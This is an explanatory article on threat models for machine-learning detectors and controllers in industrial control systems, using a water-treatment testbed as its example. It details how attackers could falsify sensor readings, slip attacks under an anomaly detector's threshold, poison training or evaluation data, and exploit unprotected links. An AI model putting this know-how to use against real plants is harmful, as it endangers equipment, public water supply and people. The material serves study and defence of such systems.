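# Threat models for machine learning in cyber-physical systems: what an attacker can reach, read and change

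## What is a cyber-physical system, and where does machine learning sit in it?

A cyber-physical system (CPS) is a system in which networked computers sense and control a physical process. Examples include water works, power grids, railways, cars and factory robots. Under one definition in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *cyber physical systems*, the computing and physical parts together determine the system's behavior. A CPS that runs an industrial process, such as water treatment or power supply, is an industrial control system (ICS). The broader term operational technology (OT) covers programmable equipment that monitors or moves something physical.

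In a cyber-physical system (CPS), measurements of a physical process direct a pump, valve or motor, which changes the process and therefore the next measurements. This feedback distinguishes a CPS from a network of sensors. Olowononi, Rawat and Liu (2021), in *Resilient Machine Learning for Networked Cyber Physical Systems*, attribute the spread of machine learning in these systems to the volume of data that their sensors produce. A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes largely from examples rather than from rules an engineer wrote, so an attacker who can tamper with the data can change the model's output. A threat model (a statement of what an attacker wants, knows, can reach and can change) therefore has to start from where the data go.

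### A small water plant

The Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT) is a small working plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. It purifies five gallons (about 19 litres) of water a minute in six stages. Researchers have used its data in many experiments on attacks and detectors. *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment* (Goh, Adepu and colleagues, 2017) describes its equipment piece by piece, and the first stage alone is enough for a shared example.

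Raw water enters a tank through a motorised valve. A flow meter, FIT-101, measures the inflow, and a level sensor, LIT-101, measures the height of the water in millimetres. A pump, P-101, sends the water on to the second stage. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small computer on site, reads the sensors and drives the valve and the pump. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) presents this control loop as the basic unit of such plants. A sensor takes a measurement, a controller compares it with a target, and an actuator acts on the process.

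Each of the six stages has its own PLC. The supervisory system, known as SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), sits above the PLCs and gathers readings for the control room. It can also override the PLCs' own programs, according to *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*, a page by iTrust, the centre that runs the testbed. Beside it, a server called the historian records the plant's readings once a second.

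### One reading, from the tank to the pump

Suppose LIT-101 measures 700 mm. The reading first crosses the *sensor link*, the path from sensor to PLC. In SWaT, this is a ring network called Level 0. The PLC immediately uses the reading in its own control logic and also sends it over the *supervisory link*, the path from PLC to SCADA. In SWaT, this is a star network called Level 1. Both networks can run over cable or radio.

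A model in the control room might take the reading at this point, together with the inflow, the state of the pump and the last few seconds of each. Its output is a number or a label, such as a forecast of the level in ten minutes or a score for how odd the readings look. If the output only lights a warning on a screen, a person decides what happens next. If it changes a target level or switches P-101, the instruction travels down the *command link*, the path from a decision to the actuator.

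These names refer to data paths, and more than one path can share a cable. In SWaT, the same ring carries both sensor and actuator data, so an attacker on one wire may control both links. A model inside the PLC depends only on the sensor link for its readings, while a model in the control room also depends on the supervisory link.

### From stored readings to a trained model

The historian's records also serve as training data. In training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, until the model performs well on past examples. Goh and colleagues ran SWaT for eleven days, seven normal and four with attacks, and collected 946,722 samples, each with values for 51 sensors and actuators. For many plants, training happens elsewhere, on an engineer's workstation or a vendor's cloud service. The *training-data link* carries the records from the plant to the training store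 there.

Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, followed the usual workflow on SWaT data. For most of their detectors, they set aside 70% of the samples for training, 15% for choosing the alarm threshold, and 15% for measuring final performance. They trained only on the normal samples in the training set. Plants constantly record normal operation but almost never record attacks, so operators often have only the data to build a model of normal operation.

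The last two parts are evaluation data, which engineers hold back so that they can judge the model on readings absent from its training. Many authors call the final part "test data", but others use the same term for the readings a model receives after deployment. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's catalogue of attacks on models, define "testing data control" as the power to alter samples at deployment time. Ozbek and colleagues use "test set" to mean a fixed archive that their attacker never touches. Altering the readings a deployed model receives misleads the model, whereas altering the archive makes a bad model look good or a good one look bad. "Live input" is a clearer name for what a deployed model receives.

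Deployment puts the finished model into use. The model file travels over the *model-delivery link* from the training site to the machine that will run it, which may be a server in the control room or the PLC itself.

The cycle then repeats because plants change as equipment wears, operators alter recipes and the weather shifts. *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race* (2025) describes the resulting concept drift, in which a model built on data from six months ago may no longer match what is normal today and so raises more false alarms. Retraining on recent data corrects this, but each round sends new data over the training-data link and a new model over the model-delivery link, so an attacker who missed the first training gets further chances.

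Two kinds of attack follow from this life cycle. Evasion alters live inputs so that a trained model gives a wrong output. Poisoning alters training data so that the model misbehaves later.

### What the models do, and where

Engineers commonly sort a plant's equipment into the levels of the Purdue model, a hierarchy that runs from the devices touching the process up to the company's office network. These level numbers refer to layers of equipment, whereas SWaT's "Level 0" and "Level 1" refer to two networks. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, from seven countries in all, used the Purdue levels to map AI uses in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Their table includes both established and potential uses, so it is not a record of what plants run today. The middle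 column below shows where the water plant fits.

| Purdue level | In the water plant | Uses of AI that CISA lists |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | FIT-101, LIT-101, P-101 | Source of data for training models and for spotting significant deviations |
| 1: local controllers | The PLC | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing and keeping a known safe state |
| 2: local supervisory | SCADA and the operators' screens | Early signs of equipment trouble, with alerts to operators |
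| 3: site-wide supervisory | The historian | Predictive maintenance from stored data; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: enterprise networks | The water company's offices | Workflow optimisation; joint analysis of plant and business data, including threat detection |

According to CISA, predictive models typically belong to levels 0 to 3 and large language models to levels 4 and 5. Most research on attacks against plant models concerns those at levels 0 to 3.

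The security literature studies anomaly detection more than any other use of machine learning in these systems. An anomaly detector is a model trained on normal operation that raises an alarm when readings depart from it, whether the cause is a worn bearing or an intruder. Forecasting models predict future values of a quantity. CISA mentions vendors whose devices have built-in models of grid frequency, which shows whether electricity supply and demand are in balance. Predictive maintenance usually forecasts further ahead. In a fictional CISA example, an operator wants 30 days' warning of a generator's failure. A false reading that lasts ten seconds could ruin the grid forecast but barely affect the maintenance forecast.

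Vehicles and mobile robots fit the Purdue levels poorly, but the same paths exist inside them. The sensor is often a camera, and a perception model identifies objects in its images, such as lanes, pedestrians and stop signs. Olowononi and colleagues note that an autonomous car must keep making decisions from such images, such as when to change lanes and how to respond to traffic signs. There is usually no operator between the model and the steering, and the attacker may not need a network, since the scene in front of the camera is an input. Vassilev and colleagues cite, among other known cases, altered images that led models to mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs.

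### How a detector learns what is normal

Many of the detectors in this field are autoencoders, neural networks trained to copy their input. The first half of the network squeezes the readings through a bottleneck, a layer with far fewer numbers than the input, and the second half rebuilds the readings from those numbers. The network can therefore rebuild them accurately only by exploiting regularities in the data.

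A water tank has plenty of them. Nijsse, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, write down the main one, conservation of mass. For a tank with constant cross-section $A$ and water level $L$,

$$A\,\frac{dL}{dt} = Q_{\text{in}} - Q_{\text{out}},$$

where $Q_{\text{in}}$ and $Q_{\text{out}}$ are the flows in and out. Given the flows and a starting level, the later levels are nearly redundant, and a network can drop them at the bottleneck and still rebuild them. Nobody gives the autoencoder this equation. Training on normal data leaves it with some approximation of the equation, good in the conditions that the plant has been through and unreliable elsewhere.

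Abnormal readings break the regularities, so the copy comes out badly. *Detection of False Data Injection Attacks Using the Autoencoder Approach* (2020) states the principle with due caution: data that differ in structure from the training data are "highly likely" to have a larger reconstruction error. The usual measure of that error is the mean squared difference. For a window of $w$ time steps from $s$ sensors, with readings $x_{ij}$ and copies $\hat{x}_{ij}$, the score is

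$$E = \frac{1}{sw}\sum_{i=1}^{s}\sum_{j=1}^{w}\left(x_{ij}-\hat{x}_{ij}\right)^2,$$

and the detector raises an alarm when $E$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$.

In an invented example, three readings taken at the same moment, each rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, are inflow 0.60, level 0.50 and pump 1.00. If the network's copy is 0.58, 0.52 and 0.99, then $E$ is 0.0003. If the pump instead reads 0 in a state where it always ran during training, the network may return 0.40, 0.55 and 0.50, a mix of the states it can represent, and $E$ rises to 0.0975. Any threshold between these two values of $E$ separates the two cases.

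*Detection of False Data Injection Attacks Using the Autoencoder Approach* sorts the errors on the validation data and sets the threshold $\tau$ at a chosen percentile. If an operator chose the 99.5th, for instance, about one normal window in 200 would exceed it. A detector that scores a new window every second would then cross the threshold about 432 times a day in normal operation, although these crossings would group into fewer separate alarms because neighbouring windows overlap. *Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders* (2026), on engine faults, sets $\tau$ at the mean error plus a multiple of its standard deviation, such as 2.5. A larger multiple means fewer false alarms but more missed faults. No setting eliminates both, and an attacker can make changes that keep the error below the threshold.

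The score is also an average over all sensors, so a single false reading changes it little in a plant with many sensors. If one of 51 channels is off by 0.2 for a whole window and the network copies everything else as before, $E$ rises by less than 0.001. A false reading that agrees with those of nearby sensors may not raise $E$ at all, because the detector checks whether the readings fit together and has no independent measurement of the tank. Poisoning can also keep the score low. If attack readings enter the training data under the label "normal", the network learns to copy them well, and the later attack produces a low score.

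### When a wrong output reaches the plant

An error in a plant's operational technology (OT) can do more harm than a bad film recommendation because, as NIST puts it, "logic executing in OT has a direct effect on the physical world", with risks to life, the environment and equipment that is hard to replace.

Two of the 36 attacks that Goh and colleagues launched on the SWaT water-treatment testbed falsified a tank's reported level, and neither needed a machine-learning model. In one, they shut off pump P-101 and held the first tank's reported level at 700 mm for twelve minutes, aiming to make the tank overflow. The plant's readings took nearly two hours to settle again. In the other, they raised the reported level of the third-stage tank to 1,100 mm. The PLC responded by running a pump, while the real level fell below its low mark. Given enough time, the tank would have run empty and the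 pump would have been at risk of damage.

If a model replaces the PLC, the second attack becomes an evasion attack with the same result. A false reading causes the model to issue a wrong command, and the pump runs. CISA advises caution with AI that directly influences control because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

An anomaly detector does not control any equipment, so its failures cause harm indirectly. When it misses the frozen reading of 700 mm, the shut pump causes the tank to overflow, and the operators get no warning while they could still step in. An attacker who wants a flood must therefore both defeat the detector and disturb the process, which may require access to more than one link. False alarms can do damage even if the attacker does not disturb the process, since operators may halt a healthy plant or, after enough false alarms, stop responding to them.

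## How is an attacker described?

Whether an intruder could both stop pump P-101 and falsify the reading from LIT-101 depends on what the intruder knows and can reach. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on machine learning, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) argue that a system's security has meaning only relative to the goals and capabilities of a stated adversary. Threat models in this field usually describe the adversary's goal, knowledge, access and capability.

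### The four parts

The goal is what the attacker wants to happen. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) sorts goals by the property the attack violates. Getting a false level past the detector violates integrity, because the attack goes unnoticed while the system otherwise runs as usual. Overwhelming the operators with false alarms violates availability, and working out the alarm threshold from the detector's behaviour violates privacy. In a plant, the goal usually has a physical part too. *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (Teixeira, Shames and colleagues, 2012) defines a safe set of physical states, which for the tank might be every level between 200 and 1,000 mm. The attacker succeeds by pushing the plant out of that set without triggering the alarm.

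Knowledge is what the attacker knows about the model and the plant. Access is which places in the system the attacker can reach, and whether they can read or write at each one. Capability is the set of changes the attacker can make from those places, including any limits on the number, size and timing of the changes.

Access is different from capability, though the two are easily confused. Three attackers could all have access to the sensor link between LIT-101 and the PLC and still be able to do different things. Someone with a wiretap can see every level reading but change none of them. Someone who has hijacked the sensor can choose the level that the PLC receives, such as 700 mm while the tank overflows, but may see nothing of the flow meter or the pump. A jammer can only make readings go missing.

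### What the attacker knows

Biggio and Roli write the attacker's knowledge as a list of four items,

$$\theta = (\mathcal{D}, \mathcal{X}, f, w),$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the training data, $\mathcal{X}$ the set of features (the quantities that the model takes as input), $f$ the learning algorithm and $w$ the trained parameters. For an autoencoder at the water plant, $\mathcal{D}$ is the historian's record of normal operation and $\mathcal{X}$ the list of 51 channels with their scaling. The network's design and training procedure make up $f$. Its weights belong to $w$, and the alarm threshold fits there as well.

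A hat over a letter means that the attacker has only part of the item or a substitute for it. An attack with full knowledge, $(\mathcal{D}, \mathcal{X}, f, w)$, is white-box. A former contractor who knows which product the plant uses and which channels feed it, and who has kept some old plant data, would have $(\hat{\mathcal{D}}, \mathcal{X}, f, \hat{w})$, a grey-box case. The contractor can train a surrogate model on the old data and test attacks on the surrogate. Biggio and Roli put hats on all four items in the black-box case, reasoning that even an attacker with no inside information knows what the model is for and therefore roughly what kind of data trained it.

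Other authors define these terms differently. Papernot and colleagues call an attack white-box if the attacker has some information about the model or its training data, whereas Vassilev and colleagues reserve the term for full knowledge. An attacker who knows the network's design but not its weights is therefore white-box in one scheme and grey-box in the other. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) found that "black-box" was also used inconsistently: in one earlier paper the black-box adversary knew the full feature representation, in another only the raw data. The term has yet another meaning in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019), where the attacker does not know the detector's design or threshold and cannot query it, since a trial input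 might set off the alarm, but may have recorded all the data needed to train a substitute. To interpret a report that a black-box attack succeeded, the reader needs to know which of the four items the attacker had.

The tuple also has no entry for the plant. Teixeira and colleagues, who come from control theory, use a different list that includes it. Their attacker may have approximate models of the physical process, the feedback controller and the anomaly detector. An attacker who has stolen the autoencoder's weights can check whether a false reading would pass, but without knowing how fast the tank fills, they can't tell how long to keep sending it.

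### What the attacker can read and write

Papernot and colleagues describe an attacker's access by following the data from the sensor, through pre-processing and the model, to the resulting action. An attacker may interfere at any of these steps. During training, an attacker may be able to read the data, inject new records, modify existing ones, or corrupt the learning algorithm itself. The 2018 version of *SoK* ranks these powers from weaker to stronger and adds a trust model, which assigns a level of trust to each party involved. The trust model is useful for plants whose detector comes from a vendor, because a dishonest employee of the vendor could change the training code without touching any of the plant's links.

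The FAIL model of Suciu and colleagues describes an attacker along four dimensions: features, the inputs the attacker can read; algorithm, the learning method used to prepare the attack; instances, the training examples the attacker has; and leverage, the features the attacker can modify. Separating features from leverage matters because, as Suciu and colleagues note, features the attacker can only read may cancel the effect of those the attacker changes. The hijacker of LIT-101 faces this difficulty, since the detector receives the false level of 700 mm together with a true reading from the flow meter.

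Teixeira and colleagues make the same separation in the language of control. Disclosure resources are the channels that the attacker can read. Disruption resources are the means of interfering, whether with the data or with the process itself. For sensor data, they write

$$\tilde{y}_t = y_t + \Gamma\, b_t,$$

where $y_t$ holds the true measurements at time $t$, $\tilde{y}_t$ is what the controller receives, $\Gamma$ is a matrix of zeros and ones that marks the channels open to alteration, and $b_t$ holds the amounts that the attacker adds. Suppose $y_t$ consists of the inflow and the level $L_t$, and the attacker holds only LIT-101. Then $\Gamma$ is the column $(0, 1)^{\top}$, and choosing $b_t = 700 - L_t$ freezes the reported level at 700 mm. Write access sits in $\Gamma$, and capability in whatever limits apply to $b_t$. (To choose that $b_t$ by addition the attacker must know $L_t$;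 a hijacked sensor can simply send 700.)

Well-known attacks then differ in which resources they use:

- A wiretap uses disclosure alone and cannot disturb anything by itself.
- A denial-of-service attack blocks data and needs neither knowledge nor reading. Many digital controllers fall back on the last value received, so blocking LIT-101 can also leave the PLC acting on a frozen level.
- A replay attack records readings and later sends them again. It needs no model of the plant, but the attacker must be able to read and write the same channels.
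- A bias injection slowly adds a constant error. It takes limited knowledge of the model and no reading of the plant's current state.
- A zero-dynamics attack sends false commands whose effect on the measurements is zero. It needs no reading either, but the attacker must know the plant's dynamics perfectly.

An attacker can therefore use knowledge of the system to make up for limited access to its data, or the reverse. Teixeira and colleagues applied their scheme to a physical system by carrying out four of their attack scenarios on a wirelessly controlled laboratory process with four water tanks.

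Some attackers can act on a plant without using any communication link. In *CPDY*, Rocchetto and Tippenhauer (2016) modelled a tank based on the SWaT plant, with a valve on the inflow, a pump on the outflow and a hand-operated valve between tank and pump. They used a verification tool to search for ways to make the tank overflow. When SCADA commanded the valve and the pump, the tool found that an attacker could easily cause an overflow by dropping the PLC's messages to SCADA. When the PLC acted directly on the sensor's analogue signal, the tool found no attack for the standard Dolev-Yao attacker, who controls the network but cannot break encryption. A person standing next to the tank could still close the hand valve, but the original rules could not express this. Rocchetto and Tippenhauer therefore added rules for physical presence, which let them derive physical attacks formally.

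### Profiles of attackers

Another approach starts from who the attacker is. *On Attacker Models and Profiles for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Rocchetto and Tippenhauer, 2016) calls such a description a profile, a template for a class of attackers. It distinguishes a profile from an attacker model, which should specify every possible interaction with the system. The paper describes attackers under three headings: knowledge, resources (including money, tools and distance from the plant) and psychology (including aim, persistence and the wish to stay hidden). Most of the items under these headings are graded on a three-level scale.

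Their six profiles are the basic user, the cybercriminal, the hacktivist, the insider, the nation-state and the terrorist. The insider acts alone on a low budget but is the only one with advanced knowledge of the system. To test the profiles, they converted the grades to numbers from 1 to 3 and measured the distance from each of 23 profiles in earlier work to each of their own. For 21 of the 23, the nearest profile was the one they expected. But they had built the six from the same literature, so the match shows that the profiles summarise that literature well and is no evidence about real attackers. Automatic clustering had put more than 47% of the same 23 profiles in the wrong group.

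Attacker profiles also become outdated. *Attacking Operational Technology Without Specialized Knowledge* (Kempinski, Sciancalepore and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker who deliberately targets operational technology with at most basic, generic skills. Such attacks were previously thought to require specialised knowledge as well.

A profile helps an engineer decide which attackers to plan for, but it does not specify what data a model will receive. An engineer who expects a nation-state attacker can assume money and patience, but still does not know whether that attacker can write to LIT-101.

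### How the schemes line up

In the NIST catalogue of March 2025, the most recent of the general schemes, Vassilev and colleagues list six attacker capabilities. Four give the attacker control over training data, the model's parameters, live inputs and source code, respectively. The fifth, query access, lets the attacker submit inputs and see the outputs. The sixth, label limit, is a restriction under which the attacker can add training examples but cannot choose their labels. By the definitions above, most of these capabilities are access, and none specifies an amount.

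| Scheme | Goal | Knowledge | Access | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues | Confidentiality, privacy, integrity, availability | White-box or black-box | Steps of the data pipeline; reading of training data | Altering inputs; injecting or modifying training data; corrupting the algorithm |
| Biggio and Roli | Integrity, availability, privacy | $(\mathcal{D}, \mathcal{X}, f, w)$ | Live inputs only, or training data too | A space of allowed modifications |
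| Suciu and colleagues (FAIL) | Separate "success constraints" | Features, algorithm, instances | Readable features; writable features (leverage) | Leverage, plus budgets such as a number of poisoned records |
| Teixeira and colleagues | Leave the safe set without an alarm | Models of plant, controller and detector | Disclosure and disruption resources | The added signal $b_t$; direct physical interference |
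| Rocchetto and Tippenhauer (profiles) | Aim, under psychology | Offensive skill; knowledge of the system | Distance; credentials | Indirectly, through tools, manpower and money |
| Vassilev and colleagues (NIST) | Availability, integrity, privacy | White-, grey- or black-box | Control of data, model or code; query access | Kind of change, with label limit as a restriction |

The fit is inexact in places. For example, FAIL's "features" entry counts as both knowledge and read access, because an attacker who can read a channel also knows that it exists.

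### Capability as a set of allowed changes

To test a model against an attacker, an engineer must describe the attacker's capability in a form that a computer can search. Let $x$ be the true input, which the model would receive if nobody interfered, and let $S(x)$ be the set of altered inputs $x'$ that the attacker can make the model receive instead. Evasion is possible at $x$ if at least one member of $S(x)$ produces the output that the attacker wants. *RobustBench* (2020), a benchmark for image classifiers, defines the threat model by such a set. Its main measure, robust accuracy, is the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly under every allowed change.

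Authors usually describe the set by the size of the difference $\delta = x' - x$, and there are several ways to measure size:

- $\|\delta\|_0$ is the number of entries that changed (strictly speaking not a norm, though everyone calls it one).
- $\|\delta\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute changes.
- $\|\delta\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, the ordinary straight-line distance.
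- $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest single change.

For an image with pixel values between 0 and 1, a common choice is

$$S_{\text{image}}(x) = \{x' \in [0,1]^d : \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\},$$

which lets the attacker change every pixel, but each by no more than $\varepsilon$. For a plant with $n$ sensors, each rescaled to the same range, an attacker who controls $k$ of them has roughly the opposite freedom:

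$$S_{\text{sensors}}(x) = \{x' \in [0,1]^n : \|x' - x\|_0 \le k\}.$$

At most $k$ readings change, and each can take any value in its range.

These norms can rank the same two attacks differently, as an example from the water plant's 51 channels shows. Shifting every channel by 0.02 gives $\|\delta\|_0 = 51$, $\|\delta\|_1 = 1.02$, $\|\delta\|_2 \approx 0.14$ and $\|\delta\|_\infty = 0.02$. Moving only the level sensor LIT-101 by 0.8 gives $\|\delta\|_0 = 1$ and 0.8 for each of the other norms. The second attack is smaller by the sum of changes, but its largest single change is 40 times as big. Even if a detector withstands every shift of up to 0.02 per channel, that doesn't show whether it can withstand a hijacked level sensor.

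The limit on changes to an image is based on what the human eye notices. A slight change spread over all the pixels leaves a picture looking the same or a little blurred. An operator who sees 700 mm on a screen has no true picture of the tank to compare it with, so the reading looks no more suspicious when it is far from the true level. Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that adversarial inputs should be as close as possible to the originals. They argue that an attacker will use whichever allowed changes make the wrong output most certain.

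A limit on the number of sensors still gives the attacker too much freedom, because it allows any group of that size. With $k = 4$ and 51 channels, there are 249,900 possible groups, while a real intruder usually controls one particular group, such as the sensors wired to one PLC. Erba and colleagues therefore tested both an attacker who picks the best $k$ sensors and one whose sensors are determined by the network's layout. Altering just four of 82 sensors in data from a water-distribution testbed cut the share of attacks that their detector caught from 0.68 to 0.12.

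Upper and lower bounds on each entry can express a fixed group. Biggio and Roli set both bounds equal to the true value wherever the attacker cannot write, which pins that entry in place. Bounds can also be lopsided. A person warming a temperature probe with a lighter can raise its reading but not lower it. A more flexible version appears in *Don't Waste the Noise* (2026), a paper on image models whose set gives each entry $i$ its own limit $E_i$ and adds a limit $b$ on the average change over all $D$ entries:

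$$|\delta_i| \le E_i \ \text{ for every } i, \qquad \frac{\|\delta\|_1}{D} \le b.$$

In a plant, $E_i$ could be zero for a sensor out of the attacker's reach, small for one that a second instrument checks, and the full range for one that the attacker has hijacked. The paper also separates the set of feasible changes from the method an attack uses to choose among them, so a better search method does not make the attacker more capable.

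For detectors that read a window of time, $k$ should count channels rather than individual values, and the length of the attack should be a separate limit. If SWaT's historian stores a value each second and the attacker falsifies LIT-101 for twelve minutes, 720 values change, but they all come from one sensor. The attacker also has to choose each false reading before seeing the true ones that follow, so a set of allowed changes is too large if it lets the attacker alter the whole window with hindsight.

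*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) concedes that norm limits match real threats poorly, but defends them by arguing that a model that fails under small norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones. That inference is sound if the realistic attacker can also make the small changes, as is often the case for images. It can fail in a plant, where an attacker who controls one sensor cannot alter all 51. A detector that is fragile under tiny shifts across all the sensors may resist that attacker quite well.

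Evaluating a model at a single attack budget can also mislead. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting performance against attack strength, because the model that is more accurate without an attack may perform worse under one. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) likewise treats the whole curve, rather than one fixed $\varepsilon$, as the main evaluation tool. For the water plant, the horizontal axis would be the number of sensors the attacker controls.

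### Budgets for training data

Poisoning needs its own limits, since an attacker who could rewrite the entire training set could teach the model anything. The usual budget is a share of the records. Papernot and colleagues cite a theorem by Kearns and colleagues: if an adversary can corrupt a share $\beta$ of the training examples, no learning algorithm can guarantee an error rate of $\epsilon$ or less unless

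$$\beta \le \frac{\epsilon}{1+\epsilon}.$$

For 90% accuracy, $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and $\beta$ must stay below about 9.1%. For the 946,722 samples from SWaT, that is about 86,000 samples, or just under one day of readings out of eleven. This figure is only a rough guide, because the theorem concerns classifiers that learn from labelled examples, and most plant detectors learn from normal data alone. The theorem gives the limit beyond which no method can guarantee that accuracy, but a particular method may fail well below it.

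What the attacker may do to each record matters as much as the number of records. Papernot and colleagues describe experiments on support vector machines, an older type of classifier, in which the attacker could change only the labels. Flipping about 40% of the labels at random was enough to degrade the model, and flipping 30% did similar damage when the attacker started with the records the model classified with the highest confidence. A detector trained on "normal" data has in effect a single label, so any record an attacker inserts into the training store is automatically treated as normal.

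A budget can also limit the total size of the changes. If the training set is a table $D$ with one row per record, and $D'$ is the table after tampering, the Frobenius norm

$$\|D' - D\|_F = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} (D'_{ij} - D_{ij})^2}$$

does for the table what $\|\delta\|_2$ does for a single input. It suits an attacker who nudges many stored readings slightly, whereas a count of records suits one who inserts a few wild ones. Suciu and colleagues add a limit on side effects. They divide the poisoned model's performance by that of the clean model, and an attacker who wants to stay hidden has to keep this ratio close to 1, or the engineers will notice that something is wrong.

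The remaining budget is how long the attack can last, which matters most where a plant retrains its model regularly. Papernot and colleagues describe an attack by Kloft and a co-author on a simple anomaly detector that stores the average of recent data and raises an alarm when a reading is too far from it. By feeding in well-placed points at each retraining, the attacker gradually shifts both the average and the alarm boundary.

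A simplified case shows how the duration of an attack and the attacker's share of the training data interact. Suppose each retraining uses only fresh data, the detector discards anything further than $r$ from the current average, and the attacker supplies a share $\beta$ of the records, always at distance $r$. If the honest data don't shift, the average moves by $\beta r$ in the first round and by less in each later round, and the total never exceeds $\beta r/(1-\beta)$. With 5% of the records, the attacker moves the average by $0.05r$ in the first round and by at most $0.053r$ in total. To move the boundary further, the attacker needs a larger share, which they can also get by blocking honest records before they reach the training store.

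## What does it mean to assume that the data travel over insecure channels?

Researchers often describe an attacker's access and capability together by assuming that a model's training and test data travel over insecure channels. An insecure channel is a link on which the attacker can read, block, delay, replay, alter or insert messages. The idea comes from research on cryptographic protocols, the rules that two parties follow to exchange messages safely.

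### From secret messages to sensor readings

*On the Security of Public Key Protocols* (Dolev and Yao, 1983) studies how two people can share a secret over a network that a third person controls. Encryption usually defeats someone who only taps the line, so the paper considers an active "saboteur" who can obtain any message on the network. The saboteur is also a legitimate user, who can start conversations with others and receive messages from them, but cannot break the encryption or learn anyone else's private key.

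Such an attacker can still learn a secret. Suppose Alice encrypts a secret for Bob and attaches her name in plain text. Bob confirms receipt by encrypting the secret for whoever the message names as its sender and sending it back. The attacker intercepts Alice's message, replaces her name with their own and forwards it to Bob. Bob follows the protocol and sends back the secret, encrypted so that the attacker can read it. Moving Alice's name inside the encrypted part fixes the protocol, but then adding another layer of encryption breaks it again. Because intuition is such a poor guide to whether a protocol is secure, Dolev and Yao wanted proofs that cover everything the attacker might do, including attacks that work only if Alice happens to start a conversation at the right moment.

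The Dolev-Yao attacker is still the usual starting point for checking protocols. *Graded Symbolic Verification with a Fuzzy Dolev-Yao Attacker Model* (Moran, 2026) describes an opponent who can intercept, block, replay, reorder and inject messages, but faces "perfect cryptography", which reveals nothing without the right key. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003) describes a similar attacker for writers of Internet standards. This attacker has nearly complete control of the channel but does not control the computers at the two ends.

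Surveys of machine learning in cyber-physical systems give similar reasons for concern about the links. Olowononi and colleagues point to the wireless transmission of data between sensors and actuators, and Wang, Ko and colleagues, in *Evasion Attack and Defense on Machine Learning Models in Cyber-Physical Systems*, point to the growing traffic among connected devices. Singh, Wazid and colleagues (2022) present a threat model for this setting in *Machine learning security attacks and defense approaches for emerging cyber physical applications*. They warn that the traditional routine of training and testing may not work well in a system on the Internet, because hackers can exploit the existing security mechanisms and poison the models' input data.

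*A Formal Approach to Physics-Based Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lanotte, Merro and colleagues, 2019) gives a more exact version of this assumption. The attacker sits between the plant and its controller and can read and replace sensor readings, or read, drop and replace commands. The paper describes a class of attacks by listing when the attacker may tamper with each device. For the water plant, a class might allow changes to the level sensor LIT-101 from second 100 to second 820 but never to the pump P-101. The paper defines the most powerful attack in each class and proves that a system that tolerates this attack tolerates every other attack in the class, so an engineer only needs to check that one.

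Dolev and Yao's saboteur wants to read a secret, whereas someone attacking a plant usually wants it to accept a false reading. The level of a water tank may not be secret at all. Cryptography may also play a different role. The saboteur looks for mistakes in how a protocol uses encryption, but if LIT-101 sends its readings with no cryptographic protection, the attacker can simply write "700 mm". Anyone who assumes insecure channels should therefore state which links, if any, have cryptographic protection.

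### Two kinds of test data

The "test data" in this assumption may be live inputs or evaluation data, and official documents use "test" in both senses. The NIST catalogue by Vassilev and colleagues (2025) places model testing before deployment, even though its term "testing data control" concerns deployed models. NIST's 2019 draft taxonomy equates testing with inference, the use of a trained model on new data. Olowononi and colleagues likewise place "testing stage" attacks after training.

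An attacker who alters live inputs has to do so as fast as the plant operates. A false level reading that arrives a minute late is useless against a controller that acts every second.

Altering evaluation data leaves the model's parameters as they were, but it can shift the alarm threshold as well as the engineers' judgement of the model. Suppose an engineer sets the threshold at the 99.5th percentile of the reconstruction errors on 10,000 normal windows, which is the 9,950th error in ascending order. An attacker who alters 51 of the windows so that they have the largest errors fills places 9,950 to 10,000. The threshold is now the smallest of the attacker's 51 errors. With about half a percent of these windows, the attacker can set the threshold at almost any level and later run an attack whose score stays beneath it. (An absurdly high threshold might make the engineer look twice, so a careful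 attacker would raise it only as far as the later attack needs.)

Training and evaluation sets often cross the same link, because engineers split the records after they arrive. If the split is random, an attacker who falsifies 5% of the records on that link falsifies about 5% of each set. The model learns the false records as normal, and the evaluation may not reveal the problem because it contains the same kind of false records. Engineers can avoid this by keeping a separate evaluation set from a trusted source.

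Controlling a channel also gives an attacker access to data only while they are crossing it. An attacker who taps the training-data link today cannot change last year's records if they are already in the training store. To reach them, the attacker would have to break into the store or wait for someone to copy the records over an insecure link again.

### What each power is good for

The table below assumes that the link has no cryptographic protection and that the receiver accepts any well-formed message. Each column also assumes that the attacker is on the link that carries the data in question.

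| Power | Training data | Evaluation data | Live inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Collect records for a surrogate model | Estimate the alarm threshold and the model's weak spots | Follow the plant's state and choose when to strike |
| Block | Keep a normal condition, such as a pump restart, out of the records, so that it later causes false alarms | Remove the cases that the model handles badly, so that it looks better | Blind the model, or leave the controller acting on the last value |
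| Delay | Make a retrained model out of date; mismatch channels if the store orders records by arrival | Judge a new model on old conditions | Make the model respond to a level that the tank has already passed |
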